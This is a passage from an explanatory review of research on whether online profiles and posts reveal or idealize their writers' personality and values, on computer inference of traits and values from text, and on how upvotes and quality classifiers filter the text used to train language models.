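The judges' ratings were related to the owners' actual personalities on every trait except neuroticism, where the link was weak, and the owners' ideals had no detectable additional effect. Accuracy was still modest, since a correlation of 0.39 means that actual extraversion accounted for about 15% of the variation in the judges' average ratings. For a single judge, the correlation was only 0.25, which better indicates how much the man scrolling through the office worker's account could learn on his own.

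The data don't establish Back et al.'s conclusion that people were not using their profiles to promote an idealized identity. With 236 people, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.02 to 0.23, so there could have been some idealization of openness and neuroticism.

A correlation also can't detect exaggeration that everybody shares. If three people score 2, 4 and 6 for extraversion and their profiles make them look like a 3, a 5 and a 7, the correlation is perfect, although all three seem more outgoing than they are. The test using ideals has a similar weakness, because if nearly everyone would like to be very conscientious, their ideals hardly differ and can't predict which of them looks more conscientious. Goffman thought that performances tend to favour values a whole society honours, and this method is least likely to detect that kind of idealization.

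A profile's accuracy is also weak evidence of what its owner was trying to do. One of the researchers acknowledged in ABC News' *Online Identities Likely to Match Reality* that people might be trying to look good and "failing to pull it off".

### Personal websites and guessing games

An earlier study, Vazire and Gosling's *e-Perceptions* (2004), did find some idealization. Eleven students rated the owners of 89 American personal websites on five personality traits. Vazire and Gosling compared these ratings with an average of each owner's self-report and reports from two people who knew the owner well. The correlation averaged 0.42 across the traits, ranging from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.63 for openness.

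With actual personality held constant, the owners' ideals still predicted how extraverted and agreeable they seemed (standardized coefficients of 0.24 and 0.34). For agreeableness, the ideal self was a better predictor than the actual self, which had a coefficient of 0.12. Vazire and Gosling contacted 385 owners, and only 89 agreed to take part. The study may have underestimated idealization, because people with the most embellished websites had a reason to refuse.

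Vazire and Gosling found idealization and Back et al. did not, perhaps because website owners wrote almost everything on their pages, whereas Facebook users' friends could add to theirs. But the samples also differed in gender and age, and either difference could have affected the results. Most of the website owners were men, and their average age was 31. Most of the people in the later study were women, and none was over 22.

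Evans, Gosling and Carroll, in *What Elements of an Online Social Networking Profile Predict Target-Rater Agreement* (2008), measured whether other people saw profile owners as the owners saw themselves, whether or not the owners were right. They built a website where people filled in profiles so that others could guess what they were like, and a version of it for Facebook. For each pair of visitor and owner, they correlated the visitor's 40 ratings of the owner with the owner's 40 self-ratings. The average correlation was 0.29 in 819 randomly matched pairs on the website and 0.42 in 4,484 pairs on Facebook, where the visitor had probably met the owner.

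These figures aren't comparable with those of Back et al. Most people describe themselves as considerate rather than rude, so a visitor who guessed "considerate" every time would agree with most owners without learning anything from their profiles. The website also asked people to give clues to their personality, which invited them to be accurate.

### Instagram

Strangers seem to judge personality about as accurately from Instagram accounts as from profiles on other sites, even though choosing and editing pictures might lead to more idealization. In *#Insta personality*, Osterholz, Mosel and Egloff (2022) asked 100 strangers to judge 102 users from screenshots of their accounts. They compared the average judgements with a combination of self-reports and reports from people who knew the users. The correlations ranged from 0.25 for conscientiousness to 0.44 for extraversion. For other sites,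 Osterholz and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Tskhay and Rule with correlations from 0.11 for neuroticism to 0.42 for extraversion.

*Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?* (Harris and Bardey, 2019) had reported that observers' ratings differed from users' own. But it used the profiles of only four women, too few to show whether observers could tell more extraverted users from less extraverted ones. The larger study is better evidence that strangers can learn something from an Instagram account. It tested accuracy but not idealization, so users may still have looked better than they were.

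### Judging people from their posts alone

A profile tells readers directly who somebody is, while most online text consists of separate remarks. Wang, Khuu and Jivotovski (2023), in *The self online*, collected the 20 most recent Facebook status updates from each of 158 students at Cornell University. One group of six students read only the text, and another six also saw the pictures and links. They rated each writer on six characteristics, which the researchers compared with the writers' self-reports:

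| Characteristic | Correlation, text only | Correlation, text with pictures and links |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Tendency to disclose personal things | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Self-esteem | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Independence | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Interdependence (seeing oneself through one's relationships) | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Readers could tell very little about how the students differed, except in extraversion. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier research to the use of status updates, which require readers to piece a person together from unrelated episodes. The study also examined different characteristics from the profile studies, so only the results for extraversion can be fairly compared. Readers judged extraversion less accurately than in the studies by Back et al. and Osterholz and colleagues.

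Readers of the text agreed closely about how connected each writer felt (a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), but their ratings were almost unrelated to what the writers reported. Part of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire, which asked about the past week, while 20 status updates might cover months. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between readers as proof that they have understood a writer.

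Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe connectedness as accurately perceived, because the readers' average ratings were close to the students' average self-report. The readers could tell roughly how connected the students felt on average, but not which students felt more connected than others.

The averages for self-esteem are also misleading because of how the researchers converted the writers' scores. They changed a scale of 1 to 4 into a 7-point scale by dividing by 4 and multiplying by 7, which turns the lowest possible score into 1.75 instead of 1. This gave writers an average of 5.48, compared with 5.27 from readers who saw the pictures. If we match both ends of the scales, the writers' average is about 5.26 and the difference disappears. Readers who saw only the text still gave a lower average, 4.91.

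The readers also wrote ten short statements about each writer, as the writers had done about themselves. On average, text readers made 1.45 points that matched the self-description and only 0.19 that contradicted it. Nearly everything else they wrote was about things the writer hadn't mentioned. This suggests that the posts mostly left out what the students considered important about themselves, but seldom gave readers the opposite impression. Since the researchers did not ask about ideals, the study can't show whether the students were trying to look better than they were.

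### Why an accurate profile can still be a performance

All of this is compatible with Goffman's view, since a performance can be honest. If the office worker avoids calling herself a keen runner because her friend would laugh, having an audience has made her profile more accurate.

Boasts in a profile can mislead readers about the owner's achievements but still reveal a good deal about their personality. PsyPost (2010) describes a study in which students judged fairly accurately how narcissistic the owners of 129 Facebook profiles were. The more narcissistic owners posted more self-promotional material.

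The measure of the actual self also depends partly on reputation. Osterholz and colleagues describe self-reports as part of a person's identity and other people's reports as part of her reputation. If an office worker plays the cheerful colleague both at work and online, her colleagues and a stranger may agree that she is cheerful, and both may be wrong. Vazire and Gosling checked a narrower problem, which was whether seeing the websites had influenced acquaintances' reports, since 92% of the acquaintances in their study had seen the website in question. The 13 reports from acquaintances who had not seen it agreed with the strangers' judgements about as well as the others did (0.34 against 0.35). This suggests that the websites did not explain the agreement, though 13 is a small number. Those acquaintances had presumably watched the owners perform in person, but they had also known them for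 ten years on average, long enough to see how many of them behaved when things went wrong.

Values are probably harder to judge than extraversion. According to the lens model, which many of these researchers use, strangers can judge a trait only if it leaves visible signs and they interpret those signs correctly. An outgoing person may have dozens of photographs from parties. The only sign that someone values honesty may be a statement that honesty matters, which a dishonest person could also write.

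The high accuracy for openness complicates this. Vazire and Gosling expected it because websites are full of people's interests, preferences, and religious and political beliefs, and they consider openness the trait most closely linked to values. So a page may show quite well what its owner cares about, in the sense of what she reads, admires and believes. But openness is a trait, and these studies did not measure how people rank conflicting values.

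### When each hypothesis does better

The extended real-life hypothesis is best supported for extraversion and openness when these traits are judged from full profiles that friends can see. The idealized virtual-identity hypothesis is better supported for agreeableness on websites whose owners control nearly everything, probably because almost everybody wants to seem kind and strangers have little chance to check.

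The accuracy of self-presentation may vary from person to person. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits appear to influence self-presentation authenticity on Instagram* reports that Geary and colleagues found a larger gap between the true self and the Instagram self among people who scored higher on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) or vulnerable narcissism.

Costello (2020), in *Human and Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints on Twitter*, proposed that people present themselves more honestly when their followers know one another, because they can more easily join in punishing dishonesty. This is plausible, but friends can check some claims much more easily than others. The office worker's colleagues would know at once if she invented a client on her professional profile. They would find it harder to check a claim that she cared more about the team than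 about her pay, because they might never have seen her choose between the two.

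## Inferring personality, values and moral concerns from what people write

A researcher who wants to know what the office worker is like could give her posts to a computer program instead of strangers. Such programs can rank people roughly correctly on a personality trait, but they make many mistakes. The evidence that they can do this for values is weaker. Even a program that ranked everyone correctly could miss that all the writers present themselves too favorably.

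### How the method works

Researchers start with people who have written a lot online and also filled in a questionnaire. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, used volunteers from myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. About 75,000 people supplied status updates, with an average of 4,129 words per person. (H. Andrew Schwartz, who led this study, is not the Shalom Schwartz who proposed the ten basic values.)

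The researchers then turn each person's text into numbers, called features. The simplest features come from word lists. LIWC, a widely used program, calculates the percentage of a person's words that belong to each of 64 categories, such as family and anger. Schwartz and colleagues also counted individual words and phrases, and used software to find topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. Other researchers use word embeddings, like those in the study of parenting forums, or ask a language model to rate how strongly a text expresses something.

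Next, a statistical model gives each feature a weight. In the simplest case, the predicted score is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each *x* is a feature, such as how often someone writes "party", and each *b* is a number chosen to bring the predictions close to the questionnaire scores. For extraversion, "party" would get a positive weight and "computer" a negative one, because introverts mentioned computers more.

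A model with thousands of features can easily pick up coincidental patterns. If three very outgoing people happened to mention a dentist, it might treat mentions of dentists as a sign of extraversion. Researchers therefore test the model on people whose data they did not use to set the weights. Schwartz and colleagues kept back a quarter of their volunteers for this test.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

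Researchers usually report accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and the questionnaire scores. At a correlation of 0.4, the predictions account for 16% of the variation in the scores, but the correlation is easier to picture as the chance that the predictions put two people in the right order.

Suppose the model rates the office worker as more extraverted than her friend. If the predictions and scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the questionnaire puts two randomly chosen people in the same order as the model is

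$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with a trait, the model will rank two randomly chosen people correctly on that trait 60% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to 63%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model is more accurate when the two people's scores are far apart. If it scores one person one standard deviation above average and the other one below, a correlation of 0.4 gives a 73% chance that the order is right. That would be useful for comparing large groups, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of the two people to hire.

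Even people who know someone judge her personality somewhat differently from how she describes it in a questionnaire. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Facebook friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with questionnaire scores, compared with 0.56 for a computer model that used Facebook Likes instead of text. By the same formula, the friends would order about 66% of pairs of people correctly, and the model 69%.

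### Personality

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, built a similar model from the status updates of 66,732 myPersonality users and tested it on another 4,824. The two studies found these correlations with people's own questionnaire answers:

| Trait | Schwartz and colleagues, word lists | Schwartz and colleagues, words, phrases and topics | Park and colleagues |
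|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The open-ended features clearly worked better than the word lists. However, the studies don't independently confirm each other, because both used volunteers from the same application over nearly the same period. Gender and age were also much easier to predict from the posts than personality was. Schwartz and colleagues' best model identified gender correctly 91.9% of the time, and its age estimates correlated at 0.84 with actual age.

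Personality models may partly detect how people present themselves. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of only 0.17 in the questionnaires, but 0.44 in the predictions of Park and colleagues. They suggest that the two traits share many verbal signs, including words like "great" and "wonderful" for high scores and "damn" and "bullshit" for low ones. If so, the office worker would seem both kinder and more diligent than she is because she never swears where her manager can read it.

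The predictions were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.70 between consecutive six-month periods. We cannot use this stability to tell whether the model has found personality or a front that someone keeps up for years, because both are stable. Agreement with friends is somewhat better evidence. For 745 users whom a friend had rated, the predictions correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.24 on average. Friends are an audience as well, but many had presumably also seen the person away from Facebook.

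### Values

Both of those studies are more than ten years old, as are the two main attempts to do the same for values. *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) gave 799 Reddit users a 21-item questionnaire about Schwartz's values, in which they rated how much they resembled the person briefly described in each item. The researchers then collected up to 1,000 of each user's latest posts and comments and counted words with LIWC. They found word categories associated with people's values, but described their prediction work as a preliminary exploration.

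The questionnaire itself makes prediction difficult. Most of the ten values had only two items each, and the answers to these did not always go together. Internal consistency, which is 1 when all the items measure the same thing without error, ranged from 0.27 to 0.78. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the ten values into five broader ones, all with a consistency above 0.50. If we treat this figure as the questionnaire's reliability, then with a reliability of 0.50 even a perfect reading of someone's values would correlate with her answers at only

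$$\sqrt{0.50} \approx 0.71.$$

This limit is rough because the items are meant to cover different sides of a value, which lowers consistency without making the answers less accurate. Still, a low correlation between posts and questionnaires could result from weaknesses in the questionnaire as well as in the posts.

Ryan Boyd and his colleagues think questionnaires are the weaker measure. In *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), 767 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. They also rated 57 items from the Schwartz Value Survey and wrote an essay about what they had done in the past week. The researchers identified 16 themes in the values essays by looking for words that tended to occur together, such as "honest", "trust" and "lie".

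The themes matched the survey only loosely. People who used more words about religion tended to score higher on tradition. But the honesty theme's correlation with benevolence was only 0.1 to 0.2, and many other correlations were weaker.

One participant wrote about keeping a moral standing with everyone and trying to "work hard and make money in an honest fashion". In the survey, this person scored highest on self-direction (0.88) and hedonism (0.61) and lowest on power (−1.72). Boyd and colleagues thought these scores did not indicate any particularly strong or cohesive values. That seems too harsh, since the scores show quite clearly that this person cared little about power. The participant didn't mention power in the essay, perhaps because people asked for their values rarely list the things they don't care about. Likewise, a survey with the same 57 items for everyone cannot reveal that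 someone's main aim is to be a good mother.

Boyd and colleagues also report that the essays predicted behaviour better than the survey did. But people described both their values and their behaviour in their own words, in the same session. Someone who likes to write about her faith may mention God in one essay and church in the other, while an equally devout person writes about her children in both. The two essays could therefore match partly because people favour the same topics in both.

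### Moral concerns

According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others, people's moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns. The usual five are care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which means avoiding what seems degrading or unholy. These concerns are narrower than Schwartz's values, which also include goals, such as pleasure and success, that people may pursue without thinking them morally right.

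Brendan Kennedy and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's moral concerns appear in their writing. They compared nearly 108,000 Facebook status updates by about 2,700 people with the same people's answers to a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. Purity was the easiest concern to detect in the updates, and fairness was consistently the hardest.

A likely reason is that concern for purity often goes with religion, which has a distinctive vocabulary. Nearly everyone claims to care about fairness, and people can complain of unfairness in many ways without using the word. They may also cut such complaints before posting, as the office worker did with "unpaid as usual", her only remark about fairness. A program given only her public posts might rate her concern for fairness as low.

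### Rating texts without asking their writers

Large language models can use the whole sentence in which a word appears, so they should be better than word lists at recognizing the values a text expresses. But many studies that use them never ask the writers about their own values. *Value Faces* is a partial exception, because its participants said whether they recognized the differences a model had found in their chats.

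Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained smaller language models on texts that people had already labelled for values. One model predicted whether a Reddit post or comment was relevant to each of Schwartz's ten values, and another predicted whether it was for or against the value. The researchers applied both models to posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits (Reddit's forums) and averaged the results for each forum. They excluded posts and comments with fewer than ten upvotes, so the averages describe text that other users liked.

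They then compared some of these averages with surveys. In the forums for the 50 American states, the relevance of tradition correlated at 0.55 with how conservative a state's residents were and at 0.63 with how religious they were. This suggests that the model detected something real, but relevance means only that people were talking about tradition. The forums for religion and atheism both discussed it a lot, and the model classified both as against it on balance. People in religious states may write more about tradition because they value it, or because some of them are tired of it.

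The match did not hold across 32 countries, where the average correlation between the values in a country's Reddit forums and its residents' questionnaire answers was −0.03. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answer surveys, or that people are more reactive online. Errors in translating the posts into English could also have contributed. The researchers warn against using online text as a direct substitute for surveys.

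Readers also disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, taken from a later, more detailed version of Schwartz's list. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but only some thought it strongly expressed humility.

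The researchers measured agreement by how similarly two raters ordered the 19 values in the same post:

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| Predictions adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

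The researchers adjusted the predictions using each person's answers to 25 extra questions about posts that tend to divide readers. They could do this because some of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in other people's posts.

These correlations exaggerate the disagreement. If two people each see one value in a post, but a different one, their ratings correlate at about −0.05, even though they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the correlations with each other rather than judging them by their size. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better without extra training, but no single set of ratings can match every reader when readers disagree.

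A model that matched readers' judgments perfectly could still be wrong about the writer. If most readers see kindness in "So proud of this team", the model will learn to label it as kind, whatever the office worker who wrote it meant.

### Putting people in order and getting the level right

As with the profiles, a correlation can't detect exaggeration that everybody shares. Suppose that we somehow knew how much five writers valued benevolence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that each of them sounded 2 points more benevolent in writing:

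| Writer | Held value | Expressed value |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 7 |
| David | 6 | 8 |
| Emma | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because the calculation subtracts each column's average and so removes the 2 points. Anna is 2.8 below average in both columns, and Emma is 3.2 above. Yet anyone who took the posts at face value would think the group much kinder than it is. Collecting more posts would not help, because an error that everyone shares does not cancel out in a large sample the way random errors tend to.

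A model trained on questionnaires can correct for the tilt. If the five writers answered their questionnaires accurately, training would set *b*<sub>0</sub> to −2, which subtracts 2 from the benevolence in their posts. So a shared tilt matters little to researchers like Park and colleagues, who want to predict questionnaire scores, but much more to someone who has only the posts and wants to know what people value.

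The tilt can also change which value seems to come first. Suppose Carla values power at 6 and benevolence at 5, and everyone's posts understate power by 1 point and overstate benevolence by 2. In her posts, power falls to 5 and benevolence rises to 7, so she seems to value benevolence more than power when the opposite is true. This reversal is a serious mistake, because people differ mainly in how they rank values. A study that reported only correlations would not reveal it, because the correlation across the five writers would still be perfect for each value taken separately.

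Chen and colleagues and Boyd and colleagues both adjusted each person's questionnaire scores for their average rating across all the values. This helps with people who rate everything as important. If Carla rated all ten values 2 points too high, the adjustment would remove the error. It would not help if she inflated only her ratings of the admirable ones, because the gap between benevolence and power would still be wrong.

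### Questionnaires have an audience too

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Questionnaires about values are prone to it, since few people like to admit that they want power over others. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it could have affected their results. Their volunteers used myPersonality, which let people share their test results with friends, so some may have taken the test partly for the same readers who saw their status updates.

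If the five writers each overstated their benevolence by 1 point on the questionnaire, a model would learn to subtract 1 point instead of 2 from the scores of their posts. Its predictions would match the questionnaire scores perfectly, but all of them would be 1 point too high.

The bias can also create a correlation when people differ in how much they flatter themselves. Imagine that self-flattery has a correlation of 0.6 with people's questionnaire scores and 0.6 with the estimates from their posts, and that the scores and estimates have nothing else in common. They would still have a correlation of

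$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36,$$

which is close to the average of 0.38 that Park and colleagues found for personality. A model could therefore look fairly accurate when it had detected only who likes to make a good impression.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for their results. Predicted extraversion correlated at 0.23 with people's number of Facebook friends, which is harder to inflate than a questionnaire answer. Values are harder to check this independently. Boyd and colleagues point out that researchers who compare value questionnaires with other questionnaires are often comparing parts of the same self-image. The essays in their study, in which people wrote about their past week, at least describe particular actions, though people still chose which actions to mention.

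## Upvotes, engagement and quality classifiers as filters on training text

Developers of language models throw away most of the text that crawlers collect. If their filters keep text expressing some values more often than text expressing others, a model will learn from a different mix of values than the one people published.

### From a forum to a training set

Suppose the office worker's anonymous question about unpaid overtime gets 40 upvotes. One reply explains the law and gets 60, while another calls her manager a thief and gets 2. The forum puts the explanation first because the readers who voted preferred it. But a crawler usually copies the whole page, so it collects both replies.

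The developers then remove duplicates. If 300 other sites had copied the explanation, the developers would keep only one or a few copies, so this step partly cancels the effect of popularity. Next, they apply simple rules about form, such as dropping pages that are very short or that repeat the same line many times. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages. Finally, in a step called mixing, the developers decide how much text to take from each source and how often to repeat it.

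| Step | What it favours | Whose approval it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forum ranking | Posts with many votes or replies | Readers who vote |
| Crawling | Pages that other sites link to and that crawlers may copy | Website owners |
| Removing duplicates | One copy of each text | Nobody's |
| Rules about form | Ordinary-looking prose | Developers who set the limits |
| Quality classifier | Pages that resemble chosen examples | Whoever chose or rated the examples |
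| Mixing | Text that improves a model's test results | Developers |

Readers' votes directly affect only the forum's ranking, but developers can later use them to select pages or choose examples for a classifier.

### Selecting pages by votes

OpenAI used votes directly in 2019 to build WebText, the training set for GPT-2. It collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI took this score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny.

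These votes are weak evidence that readers shared a page's values. If someone had linked to the plumber's answer about the boiler valve, it would be impossible to tell from the karma whether voters found his advice useful, enjoyed his joke about wives and toolboxes, or wanted others to see how bad the joke was. A page also needed only three points, so it could pass because a few members of one small forum liked it, even if most people would have hated it. WebText therefore selected for what some group of Reddit users wanted to pass on.

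### How a classifier generalizes approval

Most web pages have no votes, but a classifier that has learned what approved pages look like can still score them. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of building training sets, describes an influential example.

The researchers gave the classifier 200,000 positive examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. The other half came from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They paired each Reddit question with its highest-scoring answer, taking the longer one if two tied. They used a pair only if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments.

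The negative examples were another 200,000 pages chosen at random from a crawl already cleaned with rule-based filters. Many of these were probably good pages. The classifier learned to distinguish popular explanations and model-written answers from ordinary web text, which is different from distinguishing good pages from bad ones.

The classifier used fastText, a program that in effect gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a weight. If a page has *n* of these items, with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub>, its score is

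$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar{w}}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i.$$

An average weight of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The researchers kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. The classifier can favour a value such as kindness, fairness or obedience only if the words that express it are more common in one set of examples than in the other.

The researchers chose these examples because they led to better models. They trained models on pages selected in different ways and tested them on 22 tasks, mostly involving knowledge, language and reasoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the results were:

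| Positive examples | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Popular explanations and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

Approval by Reddit users therefore helped as a filter in one form and gave the worst results in another. Popularity among website owners did not help. When the researchers divided pages into fifths by how central their sites were in the web's network of links, no fifth did better than a random sample. They also asked a language model whether each page was useful and free from harmful content, which is close to asking about values, but this filter did worse than the fastText classifier.

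Hugging Face selected pages for FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, using a language model's ratings instead of votes. Llama 3 rated more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value at school level. The developers then trained a smaller classifier to predict these ratings and kept pages that it scored at least 3. A page explaining overtime law might pass, but a diary entry about being too tired to see one's children probably would not.

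### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines also use scores to decide how often each page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model and its training data, Dolma 3, reports that repeating higher-scoring pages more often worked consistently better than using every page above a cut-off equally often.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for each step. The company started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact copies. It then set aside pages about mathematics, code and science, as well as pages in other languages. The remaining English text shrank as follows (a token is a word or part of a word):

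| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing near-copies | 100.8 trillion | – |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 trillion | 53.4% |
| After rules | 14.9 trillion | 68.3% |
| After the quality classifier | 6.7 trillion | 55.0% |

Filtering kept less than 7% of the text, and the rules removed about four times as much as the classifier did. Audits that test only classifiers can therefore miss most of the removals.

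The rules depended on judgments about quality. Reflection AI had a language model rate thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4 and looked for rules that removed the pages with low ratings. The developers checked what each promising rule would remove before adopting it. Rules can also filter out particular topics without mentioning them. An older, widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in the mathematics, code and science pages that the company kept.

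For its English classifier, the company had a language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a smaller model on the labels. It repeated the highest-scoring pages about twice in training. It also compared classifiers on a small set of pages hand-picked for being easy to misjudge, measuring how often each one ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would get 50%. The DataComp-LM classifier scored 65%, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and the company's own 91%. The company's classifier had the advantage of learning from labels that matched the company's standards, but the gap still shows that developers mean quite different things by "quality".

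The hand-picked pages included well-written ones on taboo subjects, presumably because classifiers tend to reject such pages. This suggests that developers don't simply want respectable text, though the overall figure doesn't show how the classifier treated taboo subjects. The company also filtered out harmful content separately, so a page could be rated well written and still be removed.

The choice of negative examples matters too. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used 100,000 positive examples per language. In one variant, the negatives were pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the median and the top quarter, so pages somewhat better than average became examples of what to reject.

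Some developers rewrite text instead of rejecting it. For Nemotron-CC (2024), Nvidia had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia. If the office worker's question were rewritten this way, a model trained on the result might still learn that her employer did not pay for overtime, but it would learn less about how she felt.

### Whose pages the filters remove

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to score articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas higher. Its scores did not match other reasonable standards of quality, such as how factual a news source was.

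Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. They looked at which groups' pages fell into the lowest and highest tenths of each classifier's scores. If a classifier treated every group alike, each group would have 10% of its pages in each tenth. These are some of the groups that were furthest from 10%:

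| Classifier's positive examples | Share in the lowest tenth | Share in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 23% | Correspondents 38%, essayists 34% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 25% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilters 25%, crafters 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
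| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, people who call themselves "momma" 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The classifiers mostly favoured topics that were common in their training examples. A text's topic generally affected its quality score more than the writer's region or whether the writer was a person or an organization. Texts by people in more prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher.

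Although organizations present themselves more carefully in public, a common set of rules removed 28.3% of their pages, compared with 25.9% of individuals' pages, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The same rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to reject pages from Eastern Asia, in part because some of them mixed English with another language.

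These results don't measure values, and a home inspector may care about honesty as much as an essayist does. The figure for "momma" suggests that a filter might remove writing about family life, but those pages could have scored badly for other reasons. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row.

Filters for offensive text are a more direct test of approval. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined two word lists and two toxicity classifiers, using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. In this sample, a list of sexual words had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs had flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%)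 than of those about cisgender people (5.7%). Because the sample contained only flagged sentences, these figures don't show what share of all writing about transgender people the lists would remove.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure is probably too high for flagged text in general. But it shows that a filter can remove a lot of text that readers would accept.

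### Scoring posts for their values

Researchers could measure the effect on values directly, because programs can now score texts for the values they express. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this for feeds on X. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's list. Each user then gave every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by

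$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k,$$

where *v*<sub>k</sub> is the post's rating for a value and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the user's weight. Suppose "So proud of this team" gets 4 for achievement and 3 for caring. For a user who gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and everything else 0, the post scores 3 − 2 = 1.

GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points. A single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07, so the model was about as reliable as one reader.

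In X's own ranking, posts expressed values focused on oneself more strongly than values focused on others (4.14 against 1.55, on a measure that gives more weight to posts near the top), and pleasure was the strongest value. This fits the common complaint that ranking by engagement favors excitement over concern for others. But the comparison doesn't include unranked posts, so the result may only reflect how much people on X write about enjoying themselves.

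Users who could adjust all 19 weights produced rankings that barely correlated with X's (0.06). Their rankings increased care and concern for others more than power and achievement. Clicks are therefore a poor guide to the values people say they want to see, and a developer could easily mistake engagement for public approval.

In a blind comparison, users picked out the feed that matched their chosen weights 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the reranking was noticeable but far from obvious.

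### Do the filters favour publicly approved values?

The same ratings could show how a quality filter affects values. Let *v* be how strongly a page expresses a value, and let *k* be 1 if the filter keeps the page and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the average is then

$$\bar{v}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{v}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(k, v)}{\bar{k}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if the filter tends to keep pages that express the value and negative if it tends to drop them. This can happen even when the filter ignores values entirely. Imagine a filter that keeps 20% of explanations and 4% of personal posts, whether or not they complain about unfair treatment:

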